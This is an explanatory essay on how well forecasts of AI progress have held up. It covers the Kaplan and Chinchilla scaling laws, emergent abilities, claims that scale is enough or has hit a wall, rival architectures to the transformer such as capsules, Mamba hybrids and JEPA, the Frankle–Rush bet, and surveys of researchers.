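| | Increase in weights | Increase in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 100^0.73, or about 29 times | 100^0.27, or about 3.5 times |
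| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 100^0.5, or 10 times | 100^0.5, or 10 times |

The gap between the model sizes recommended under the 2020 and 2022 formulas widens as compute grows. With 10,000 times more compute, the recommended model is about 830 times larger under the 2020 formula and 100 times larger under the 2022 formula.

This mattered because companies were building very large models on relatively little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both learned from about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 smaller models to find out whether this was the best use of the compute. One of their three methods fitted the formula

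L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

E is the loss that no model could avoid, A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by limited text. Compute is best divided when making the model slightly bigger would reduce the loss exactly as much as the resulting cut in text would increase it, which happens when a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ. Since C = 6ND, the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)). If the two added losses shrink at similar rates, a and b are about equal and the exponent is about a half. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that Hoffmann's team had made a mistake in fitting this formula. Their corrected values, 0.35 for a and 0.37 for b, give an exponent of 0.51, which agrees better with the original team's other two methods.

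Hoffmann's team then tested the forecast by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as Gopher had. On a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects, and running it took about a quarter as much compute.

In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 0.73 result and removed its possible causes one at a time. They traced it to three choices by Kaplan's team, who had left out the computation in the network's last layer, used too long a warm-up period for small models, and failed to tune the training settings for each model size. Hoffmann's team had blamed the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the weights as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used a schedule of the same length for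 all their runs, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Porian's team found that the schedule was not essential to explaining the result.

In the same year, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song pointed to the way Kaplan's team counted weights. The team had left out the table that stores a list of numbers for each token, and this table makes up much of a small model. Suppose it takes up 25 million of the 30 million weights in a small model and 50 million of the 300 million in a larger one. The whole model has grown tenfold, but the weights outside the table have grown fiftyfold, from 5 million to 250 million. Pearce and Song calculated that counting this way, at the sizes Kaplan's team used, would give an exponent close to 0.73 even if Hoffmann's formula were exactly right.

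All these distortions were largest in small models, from which Kaplan's team had extrapolated. Banko and Brill's comparison of methods at a million words had misled people in a similar way. The team's advice about how to allocate compute was wrong, but its forecast that loss would keep falling held up. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per weight has not lasted as a rule either, because it minimises only the compute used in training. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight because a small model takes less compute to run.

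### Predicting loss and predicting skills

OpenAI used scaling laws to forecast GPT-4's final loss. Its engineers trained smaller models in the same way, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor, L = a × C⁻ᵇ + c, relating loss (L) to compute (C). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used this curve to predict its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. According to the technical report of March 2023, the prediction was highly accurate. Few forecasts in AI have been so precise over such a large range, though OpenAI published this one only with the result, so outsiders could not check it in advance.

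The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions worked well for most of the problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Nobody had an equivalent method for predicting most other skills. GPT-3's second-largest version, with 13 billion weights, solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions. The largest version, with 175 billion, solved 80%. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have seen little sign of this jump. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases and called them emergent abilities.

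Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time gets 0.6% of the answers right (0.6¹⁰). At 80% per token it gets 11% of them right, and at 95% it gets 60%. The score can seem to leap even when accuracy per token improves smoothly. This explains some of the surprises, but forecasters still could not predict when a model would get whole answers right, which is what customers need, because nobody knew in advance how quickly accuracy per token would rise on a given task.

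Larger models even did worse on some tasks. A public competition in 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered money for examples and chose 11 of them. In one, a person takes a bad bet but wins, and the model has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. Larger models more often judged the decision by its outcome and said yes. When Wei and other colleagues tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, six of the downward trends reversed at the largest size and four continued. GPT-4 later answered the questions about bets correctly. Extrapolating the decline on that task would have been a mistake, and so would inferring from the smooth fall in loss that performance on it was improving.

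### Claims that scale would be enough

Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021, wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" while he worked at OpenAI. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he recalled its argument as being that clever new techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much:

1. the amount of raw compute
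2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning a reward
6. and 7. methods of normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a large network stable during training

Amodei dated the memo to 2017, but he also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He was early on either date, writing before both GPT-2 and Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. His account comes from memory, so the emphasis may have shifted, but one commentator, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, does not think he has rewritten his own history.

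The memo's list covers data, training signal, compute and part of what the field calls algorithms, so it is much broader than the claim that compute is enough. It is hard to think of a successful system that lacked these seven things, so the hypothesis is riskier in what it leaves out. Amodei's list includes no built-in grammar, separate reasoning module or theory of intelligence, though many researchers were working on each of these at the time. Language models have done without all three, which counts strongly in his favour. But the fifth item doesn't specify which objective to use, so a forecaster in 2018 could not have learned from it that predicting text would succeed before training on reward did.

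Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought there was about a 50% chance that the trend would go all the way. He now sees a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. The forecast can be scored only if people agree on what that phrase means. Its Brier score would then be 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it does not.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American writer, made a bolder claim in his 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis", written after GPT-3 appeared. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger versions on ever more data, and sophisticated behaviour will follow because it is the easiest way to do well at all the tasks in the data. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern explains why reasoning would come late. Memorising facts lowers the loss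 a lot, while reasoning only occasionally helps to predict the next token, so a model will learn an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning.

Many specialists had dismissed GPT-3 as a waste of money. Gwern complained that two years later the same result was considered "boringly obvious". He then made predictions for the next two years and later graded several of them himself.

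| Gwern's prediction, 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Video will be the next medium that AI can generate well | Right. OpenAI showed convincing clips up to a minute long in February 2024 |
| PaLM will remain the largest "dense" transformer, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token | Right among models whose size is public |
| Mathematics may be close to a sudden advance | Right, though he offered it as a guess. DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal level at the 2024 Olympiad |
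| The largest vision models will resist pictures altered to fool them | Not shown. Gwern notes that researchers abandoned the question |
| Models will learn continually once developers train them on live data | Gwern still thinks research supports this, but developers do not rely on it |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Wrong. Waymo was giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024 |
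| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use powerful models directly | Wrong. Gwern calls this his most important mistake |

He did best on what larger models would be able to do and worst on how companies would behave. ChatGPT came out six months after he wrote the list and pushed Google and others into releasing their own chatbots. He gave no probabilities, so we can't compute a score. Still, a forecaster who had taken the scaling hypothesis seriously in 2020 would have been far better prepared for the next few years than one who followed most specialists.

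Still, this success makes the hypothesis that scale is sufficient look stronger than it is. The hypothesis includes no date or amount of compute, and developers did more than enlarge GPT-3. They added training on human preferences in 2022 and large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024.

### Claims of a wall

Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in *Nautilus* magazine in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws are observed regularities that could stop holding at any time, as Moore's law for computer chips might. He also argued that predicting words better is not the same as comprehension or truthfulness, and renewed his call for hybrid systems.

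The title was a very bad forecast. Google announced PaLM less than a month later, and GPT-4 followed within a year with the loss that OpenAI had predicted. Marcus was right that loss is an imperfect guide to what people care about, as the questions about bets show, and chatbots in 2026 still sometimes invent facts. But he used real gaps in reliability as evidence that progress was about to stall, and progress was very fast despite them.

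The reports of late 2024 deserved more attention because they came from inside the industry. That November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from enlarging pre-training had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and stopped offering it to developers that July.

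Under the scaling law Kaplan's team reported, a developer who uses ten times as much compute reduces loss by 11%, and reducing it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. An executive who has just paid for the second increase may well feel that the method has stopped working, even though the law still holds.

OpenAI has since released pre-training results that help to settle what happened. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed collection of OpenAI's own code, before any reinforcement learning. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use this measure to agree on limits to the pace of development. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022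 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

The insiders of 2024 were therefore right that progress was slow. A fall of 0.022 a year means the model's average uncertainty about the next token shrank by only about 2% annually. But pre-training never stopped improving, and anyone who inferred that it was finished failed to predict the acceleration of 2026. Raschka writes that pre-training had been making progress all along but was "boring" next to reinforcement learning. The faster rate is based on less than a year of models, so it could still turn out to be a brief catch-up.

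Broader measures show even less sign of a wall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this faster trend began, ironically, when people were saying pre-training had hit a wall. Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

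### Whether "scaling" still meant the same thing

In 2020, scaling meant training a bigger copy of the same model on more text. If the sceptics of 2024 meant that this method was giving smaller returns than before, they were largely right about that year. Enthusiasts could reply that developers had found something else to scale. Amodei counts reinforcement learning as part of his original hypothesis because reward is one of the objectives on his list. He told Patel that Anthropic sees the same scaling in reinforcement learning as it saw in pre-training, with results on many tasks improving by a roughly constant amount each time training time is multiplied by a given factor.

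The published evidence supports him only in part. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, many of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning experiments with language models. They could predict the results of long runs from short ones, as Kaplan's team had done for pre-training. But their curves were S-shaped and levelled off at a ceiling that depended on the training method. Some levelling is unavoidable, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. The dependence on method is harder to reconcile with the view that techniques hardly matter.

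Raw compute has also become a poorer measure of what companies are scaling up. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of these Claude models are far more capable than GPT-4, but used at most about five times as much compute. On the 2020 formula, that increase alone would lower the loss by only 8%. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that additional compute contributed more than better algorithms did in the decade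 up to 2023.

Pachocki still considers pre-training central. He argues that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested how well pre-training loss tracks progress by comparing downloadable reasoning models that had the same loss but were released at different times. Their scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. About half of the recent improvement in these models therefore came from something other than better text prediction, such as reinforcement learning or more computation at answer time. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models.

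## Predictions about network architecture

Kaplan's team found in 2020 that the depth and width of a transformer had little effect on its loss. That left open whether a different kind of network would do better. Since 2017, researchers have proposed hundreds of changes to the transformer and many replacements for it, and several well-known experts have predicted or bet that another architecture would overtake it.

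### How a transformer works

A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. In each layer, attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it, and a small ordinary network then processes each token separately. Attention works like this for a single token:

1. The network multiplies the token's list by three tables of learned weights. This gives a query (roughly, what information would be useful here), a key (what information this token can supply) and a value (the information itself).
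2. It compares the query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A better match gives a higher score.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the network has reached the last word of "The ball burst because it". If "ball" scores 3 and the other four words score 0, "ball" gets e³/(e³ + 4), or 83% of the weight, and the others get about 4% each. The numbers for "it" now mostly contain information about the ball.

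Statisticians had long used weighted averages of this kind, which they call kernel smoothing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* that a large and able group of machine learning researchers promoted kernel methods for years without achieving anything comparable.

The second step requires much more computation as the text gets longer. The thousandth token requires a thousand comparisons, so a text of n tokens requires n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in every layer. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens, 2 million for 2,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. The model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it writes. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* puts this storage at about 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion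 weights and a million tokens of text, which is more than most hardware can hold.

Recurrent networks, which dominated language processing before 2017, need only twice as much work to process twice as much text, because they read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. But that memory has to compress everything the network has read, and training is slow because each step has to wait for the one before. Kaplan's team found that recurrent networks predicted the first tokens of a text about as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving after about a hundred tokens. A successful rival to the transformer therefore has to retrieve details from far back in a text, train on all positions at once, and keep improving with scale.

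In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that attention's computing time must grow with the square of the input length unless a conjecture called the strong exponential time hypothesis is false. Dubach cites this as evidence that the transformer's problems are structural. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the conjecture, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The 2022 proof therefore no longer rules out a faster method, but a practical one may not exist.

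### Most improvements did not carry over

Researchers often reported that a modified transformer beat the standard one. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of these modifications in the same codebase. They kept each model's size or amount of computation close to the standard model's, trained it on the same web text, and compared the results on tasks such as summarising news, answering questions and translating.

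Most of the modifications made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor changes, or had been developed in the same code that Narang's team used. The team suspected that many reported gains depended on details of the original implementation. Gwern adds that researchers may also have tuned their own designs more carefully than the standard design used for comparison.

In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues, also at Google, tested whether the ranking of designs stays the same as models grow. They trained ten architectures at sizes from about 15 million to 40 billion weights. The best design at one size was often not the best at another. The standard transformer improved most reliably with scale, though it was not the best at every size. Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, scaled poorly.

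Gwern kept a long list of proposals for more efficient attention and concluded in mid-2023 that none had replaced the standard design outside a few niches. A forecaster who had bet against every new architecture up to then would have done very well.

Narang's team did find gains from some changes. These included a simpler way of normalising numbers inside the network, "gated" units that multiply two signals together, and mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. Developers now use all three widely. Their success is consistent with the finding that most proposals fail, but it counts against the conclusion that architecture no longer mattered.

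### Hinton's capsules

Hinton wanted to replace pooling, a central part of image recognition. Most convolutional networks used it to summarise each small area of a picture by its strongest response, which discards some information about where things are. In 2014 he told an online audience that pooling was "a big mistake" and that its success was "a disaster".

Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton published a working version of Hinton's alternative, the capsule network, in 2017. A capsule is a group of units that detects one part of an object, such as a nose. It outputs a vector whose length gives the probability that the part is present and whose direction describes its position, size and tilt. Each capsule then predicts where the whole object should be. If the nose and mouth capsules predict a face in the same place, the network strengthens their connections to the face capsule over several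 rounds. A picture with the mouth above the nose produces conflicting predictions.

The capsule network misread 0.25% of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for the team's convolutional network. But seven capsule networks working together misclassified 10.6% of small colour photographs, while the best convolutional networks of the time misclassified fewer than 4%. Later work did not close the gap. Inyoung Paik and colleagues found in 2019 that the procedures for strengthening connections often did worse than making all the connections equal or setting them at random. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued, also in 2019, that the chips and software of the time were built for standard networks and ran capsules very inefficiently, which made it hard for researchers to find out how good capsules could become.

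Hinton's 2017 paper "Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" warned that inefficiencies "may lead to" the demise of convolutional networks, but also said that capsules probably needed many more small insights. The warning had no date, so we can't score it strictly. Hinton was right that pooling was dispensable, since vision transformers do well without it. But attention replaced it rather than capsules, and Google researchers had published the transformer four months before the capsule paper.

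### The Frankle and Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on a much clearer prediction in 2022. Frankle, who became a professor at Harvard, studies how to train neural networks efficiently. Rush taught at Cornell Tech and worked at Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Their proposition, as reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the "state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" in language processing. Frankle bet for the proposition and Rush bet against it.

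Rush explained his side to Potts in *Podcast episode* (2022). He had reviewed five years of work on transformers for a talk and reached the "pretty pessimistic" conclusion that nothing important about their core structure had changed. He hoped a small lab could still find something radically new, and his candidate was S4, a state-space model by Albert Gu and colleagues.

A state-space model keeps a running memory and updates it by a fixed rule. In the simplest case, the new memory is 0.9 times the old memory plus the new input. An input then keeps 35% of its influence after ten steps but only 0.5% after fifty. The S4 model uses many such numbers, chosen so that information lasts much longer. Because the rule never changes, the computer can process a whole text at once during training, which older recurrent networks could not do.

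By October 2022, Rush thought he would lose his bet. A very large training run takes years of planning, so he expected companies to avoid risky designs. He also expected chipmakers to optimise their hardware for transformers, which would make alternatives even harder to try. He described the bet as being about the sociology of science as well as language processing.

Forecasters mostly agreed with Frankle, but the odds on the bet differed widely between two sites. In May 2024, the users will_aldred and elifland posted a version of the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus.

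| Site | Date | Chance that transformers still lead |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 90% |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | 98% |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 64% |

The last Metaculus forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0004 if Frankle wins and 0.96 if he loses. The last Manifold forecast will score 0.13 or 0.41. Neither forecast is very reliable, since only 19 people had forecast on Metaculus and Manifold uses play money. It is odd that Manifold's forecast is the lower of the two, because its question uses the looser wording "Transformer-like", which should make a "yes" more likely.

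Frankle was ahead in the bet in early December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the details of their leading models secret, but *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes GPT, Claude and Gemini as all based on the transformer. It also reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead its architecture research, and that the industry is looking for a design that is better at keeping track of a changing situation. The main uncertainty about the bet is which models count as "Transformer-like".

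### Models that are only partly transformers

Purely recurrent networks did not overtake the transformer. Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, described the recurrent network RWKV as the most significant challenger of 2023, and Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba, a more flexible state-space model, late that year. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on the same text. The pure Mamba models did well on many tasks but were worse than the transformer at copying from their input, such as finding a number in a phone book, because a fixed-size memory lacks precise recall. A hybrid that used attention in only 7% of its layers regained that recall and beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 percentage points.

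Hybrids have since become much larger. In July 2026 China's Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 2025 model with 48 billion weights. Kimi Linear uses standard attention in one of every four layers and Kimi Delta Attention, which needs less computation, in the other three.

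*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update rule for the cheaper method:

W′ = WD + β(v − WDk)kᵀ.

W is a fixed-size table that serves as memory, and k and v are the new token's key and value. D makes parts of the memory fade at different rates. WDk is what the faded memory returns for that key, and β sets how far to correct it towards the new value. If the faded memory returns 3, the new value is 5 and β is 0.5, the updated memory will return 4 (for a key of length 1). Because the table's size is fixed, each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

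Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model appears to be the same network with more reinforcement learning, according to Maier's reading of the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Maier places it near the frontier, based on Moonshot's own published benchmark results. Other companies are moving the same way. In GLM-5.3-Flash, another Chinese model, 34 of the 45 layers use a replacement for standard attention, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, contrasts Llama 3's clean, repeated stack with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which combines Mamba layers, attention and mixtures of experts.

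The trend has exceptions. MiniMax released a mostly linear-attention model in January 2025 but returned to full attention that October because its hybrid models had done worse on multi-step reasoning.

Whether these models are "Transformer-like" depends on the test:

| Model | Uses some standard attention | Mostly attention, if linear attention counts | Mostly standard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
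| Llama 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi Linear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes | No | No |
| Mamba | No | No | No |

Other betting markets use one of these tests. Under the rules of one on Manifold, hybrids do not count as a loss of dominance for transformers. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires the model to combine tokens mainly through attention, but accepts linear attention. Even that rule is hard to apply, because Dao and Gu showed in 2024 that the layers of a later version of Mamba are mathematically equivalent to a form of linear attention. Rush has reportedly said that a mixture of experts counts as a transformer if the experts are transformers, which suggests a broad definition. Under such a definition, Frankle would win even if a hybrid led every benchmark on the day the bet is decided.

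The wording matters less for judging Rush's reasoning, which was that companies would avoid major changes in expensive training runs. Moonshot nevertheless enlarged a mostly new design about 58-fold within a year. Tay's results for Performer would also have been a poor reason to abandon linear attention, because later versions could correct and erase their memories, and developers combined them with standard attention.

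### LeCun's argument that errors accumulate

LeCun's objection is to the way language models produce text, whatever layers they contain. Most write one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In lectures in 2023 he argued that such models were "doomed". If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and these chances are independent, then an answer of n tokens is right with probability

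P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being entirely correct. At an error rate of 0.01, that chance falls to 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), or about one answer in 23,000. LeCun wrote in his slides that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token carries the same risk of error and that no mistake can be corrected. Most tokens carry very little risk, because they complete a word or follow from a decision the model has already made. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens are real decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, the answer is right 82% of the time.

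Repairing mistakes changes the result even more. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability e at each step while it is on track, and recovers with probability r at each step while it is off track. Over a long task, it will be on track a fraction r/(r + e) of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 91%, however long the task is. An agent can recover, for example, by running a program, reading the error message and fixing the fault.

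AI agents can complete long tasks because they correct many of their own errors. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates that GPT-4 in 2023 had a 50% chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person about five minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the estimate was about 14 hours, with a very wide margin of error. By the end of 2026, agents often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens and no error can be repaired, an agent would need to make fewer than one error in 144,000 tokens to succeed half the time, and agents make far more errors than that.

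Still, some evidence supports a weaker version of LeCun's argument. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of a task. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found in the same year that errors are not independent. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, which makes failure on long tasks more likely than the formula assumes. Making the models larger did not solve this, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

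Failures do accumulate, but developers have greatly reduced the failure rate in models that still write one token at a time. Training for reasoning, which LeCun's defenders could call a major redesign, changed the training signal and the use of compute but not how models produce text.

### Predicting outcomes instead of tokens

LeCun set out his alternative in 2022. It is a system that predicts the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. Its core is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA:

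1. An encoder turns what a camera sees into a compact list of numbers.
2. A predictor estimates what that list will be after a given action.
3. A planner tries out possible sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

The predictor does not have to reproduce every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves. However, the encoder could make prediction trivial by producing the same list for every picture, so researchers add training rules to prevent this.

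The most impressive published result is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot arm recordings. It could control arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action. This shows that planning with learned predictions can work on simple physical tasks, but the range of tasks is still far narrower than what language models can do. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop the approach at a new company, AMI Labs, which had raised about a billion dollars by March 2026.

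At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that within five years, by January 2030, "nobody in their right mind" would use today's kind of language model, at least as the central component of an AI system. He had witnessed an earlier bet that Vapnik lost on a prediction with nearly the same wording. Even if LeCun turns out to be right, the transformer might survive, because V-JEPA 2, a model based on his alternative approach, uses vision transformers for its encoder.

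## How researchers weighed the ingredients, and what measurement finds

Most of the forecasts described so far came from individuals, several of whom had built the ingredient they recommended. Surveys show what hundreds of their colleagues thought. Researchers have also tried to measure how much each ingredient contributed, so we can compare the opinions with estimates.

### Whether scaling would be enough

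*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP) about half a year before ChatGPT came out. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who had done so. For each statement in the survey, respondents chose between agreeing, weakly agreeing, weakly disagreeing and disagreeing, with no neutral option. They then guessed what proportion of the group had agreed with each one.

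| Statement, shortened | Agreed | When we can score it |
|---|---|---|
| With the compute and data this century could provide, scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve any important language problem | 17% | In 2100, or earlier if it comes true |
| Explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | Only once systems have solved every important problem |
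| Strong priors designed by experts, such as universal grammar or symbolic systems, will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | Only once systems have solved every important problem |
| One or more of the five systems cited most often in 2030 will take "clear inspiration" from particular findings of the past half-century in linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | In 2030, if judges agree on what "clear inspiration" means |

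The two claims about necessity are unusually hard to refute because they are only about "some" problems. Translation now works without a hand-written grammar, but a defender can name another problem. A defender could also say that a chatbot uses a symbolic system when it runs a calculator program or a proof checker. Still, a researcher who agreed with the claims in 2022 probably did not expect translation, summarising and question answering to work as well as they now do without any explicit linguistic structure.

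The 2030 claim looks likely to prove false. Michael and colleagues were surprised that so many people agreed with it, because the most-cited systems of 2022 took little from cognitive science beyond rough notions of neurons, attention and tokens, all more than 50 years old. The leading systems of 2026 mostly descend from those 2022 systems.

The survey respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views were easy to score immediately. On average, they guessed that 47% of the group would agree with the statement about scaling, which was 30 percentage points too high and the largest error in the survey. They underestimated support for the other three statements in the table by 12 to 19 points. People who were "completely confident" in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, while the "slightly confident", who did best, were off by 18.5.

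A likely reason for these errors is that enthusiasts for scale were disproportionately visible, particularly on Twitter, where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey. The sample was also skewed toward Americans, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the membership of the field's main association, and toward academics, who made up 73% of respondents and few of whom could afford a large training run.

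About 83% of respondents rejected the claim about scaling, but only 50% thought linguistic structure would be necessary. At least a third must therefore have expected existing techniques to fall short for some other reason. That group has the best record so far, because developers mostly added new kinds of training after 2022. But a supporter of scaling could reply that reinforcement learning was already an established technique in 2022, when OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT.

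The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked a related question for a March 2025 report. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Nobody can score this answer, because it has no deadline and no test for general intelligence. "Current approaches" also may or may not have included reasoning models, which had only just appeared. Any score would also depend on the probabilities assigned to the respondents' words. With "unlikely" taken as a 25% chance and "very unlikely" as 5%, the Brier scores would be 0.56 and 0.90 if scaling did succeed.

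### A decade with less of everything

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 people for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. They had all published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 738 of them (17%) replied. The group asked some of them to imagine that there had been less of one ingredient over the past decade, and to estimate how much less AI capabilities would have improved.

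| Imagined change | Median estimate of lost progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much effort by researchers | 25% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware became 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 60% |

The answer about hardware is higher than a simple model of progress would allow. In a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by the same proportion, so it makes sense to measure progress by the logarithm of compute. A fivefold fall in price covers

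ln 5 / ln 20 = 1.61 / 3.00 = 54%

of the logarithmic distance covered by a twentyfold fall. If compute were the only ingredient, the world would have lost the other 46% of its progress. If half of all progress had come from other ingredients, the loss would have been only 23%. The median respondent said 60%.

Respondents may have thought that cheap hardware also improved the other ingredients. For example, a researcher who can afford ten experiments instead of two finds better algorithms, and large collections of data are more useful when someone can afford to train on them. Respondents may also have ignored logarithms. Five is a quarter of twenty, which suggests a loss of 75%, and 60% lies between that and 46%. But a simple misreading seems less likely because the question described the change as "around half as far on a log scale".

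The five answers estimate how much progress a decade would have lost with less of each input. They add up to 220%, so they can't be shares of a total. Part of the excess is double counting, since funding pays for researchers, computers and data, but hardware, training data and algorithms alone add up to 160%.

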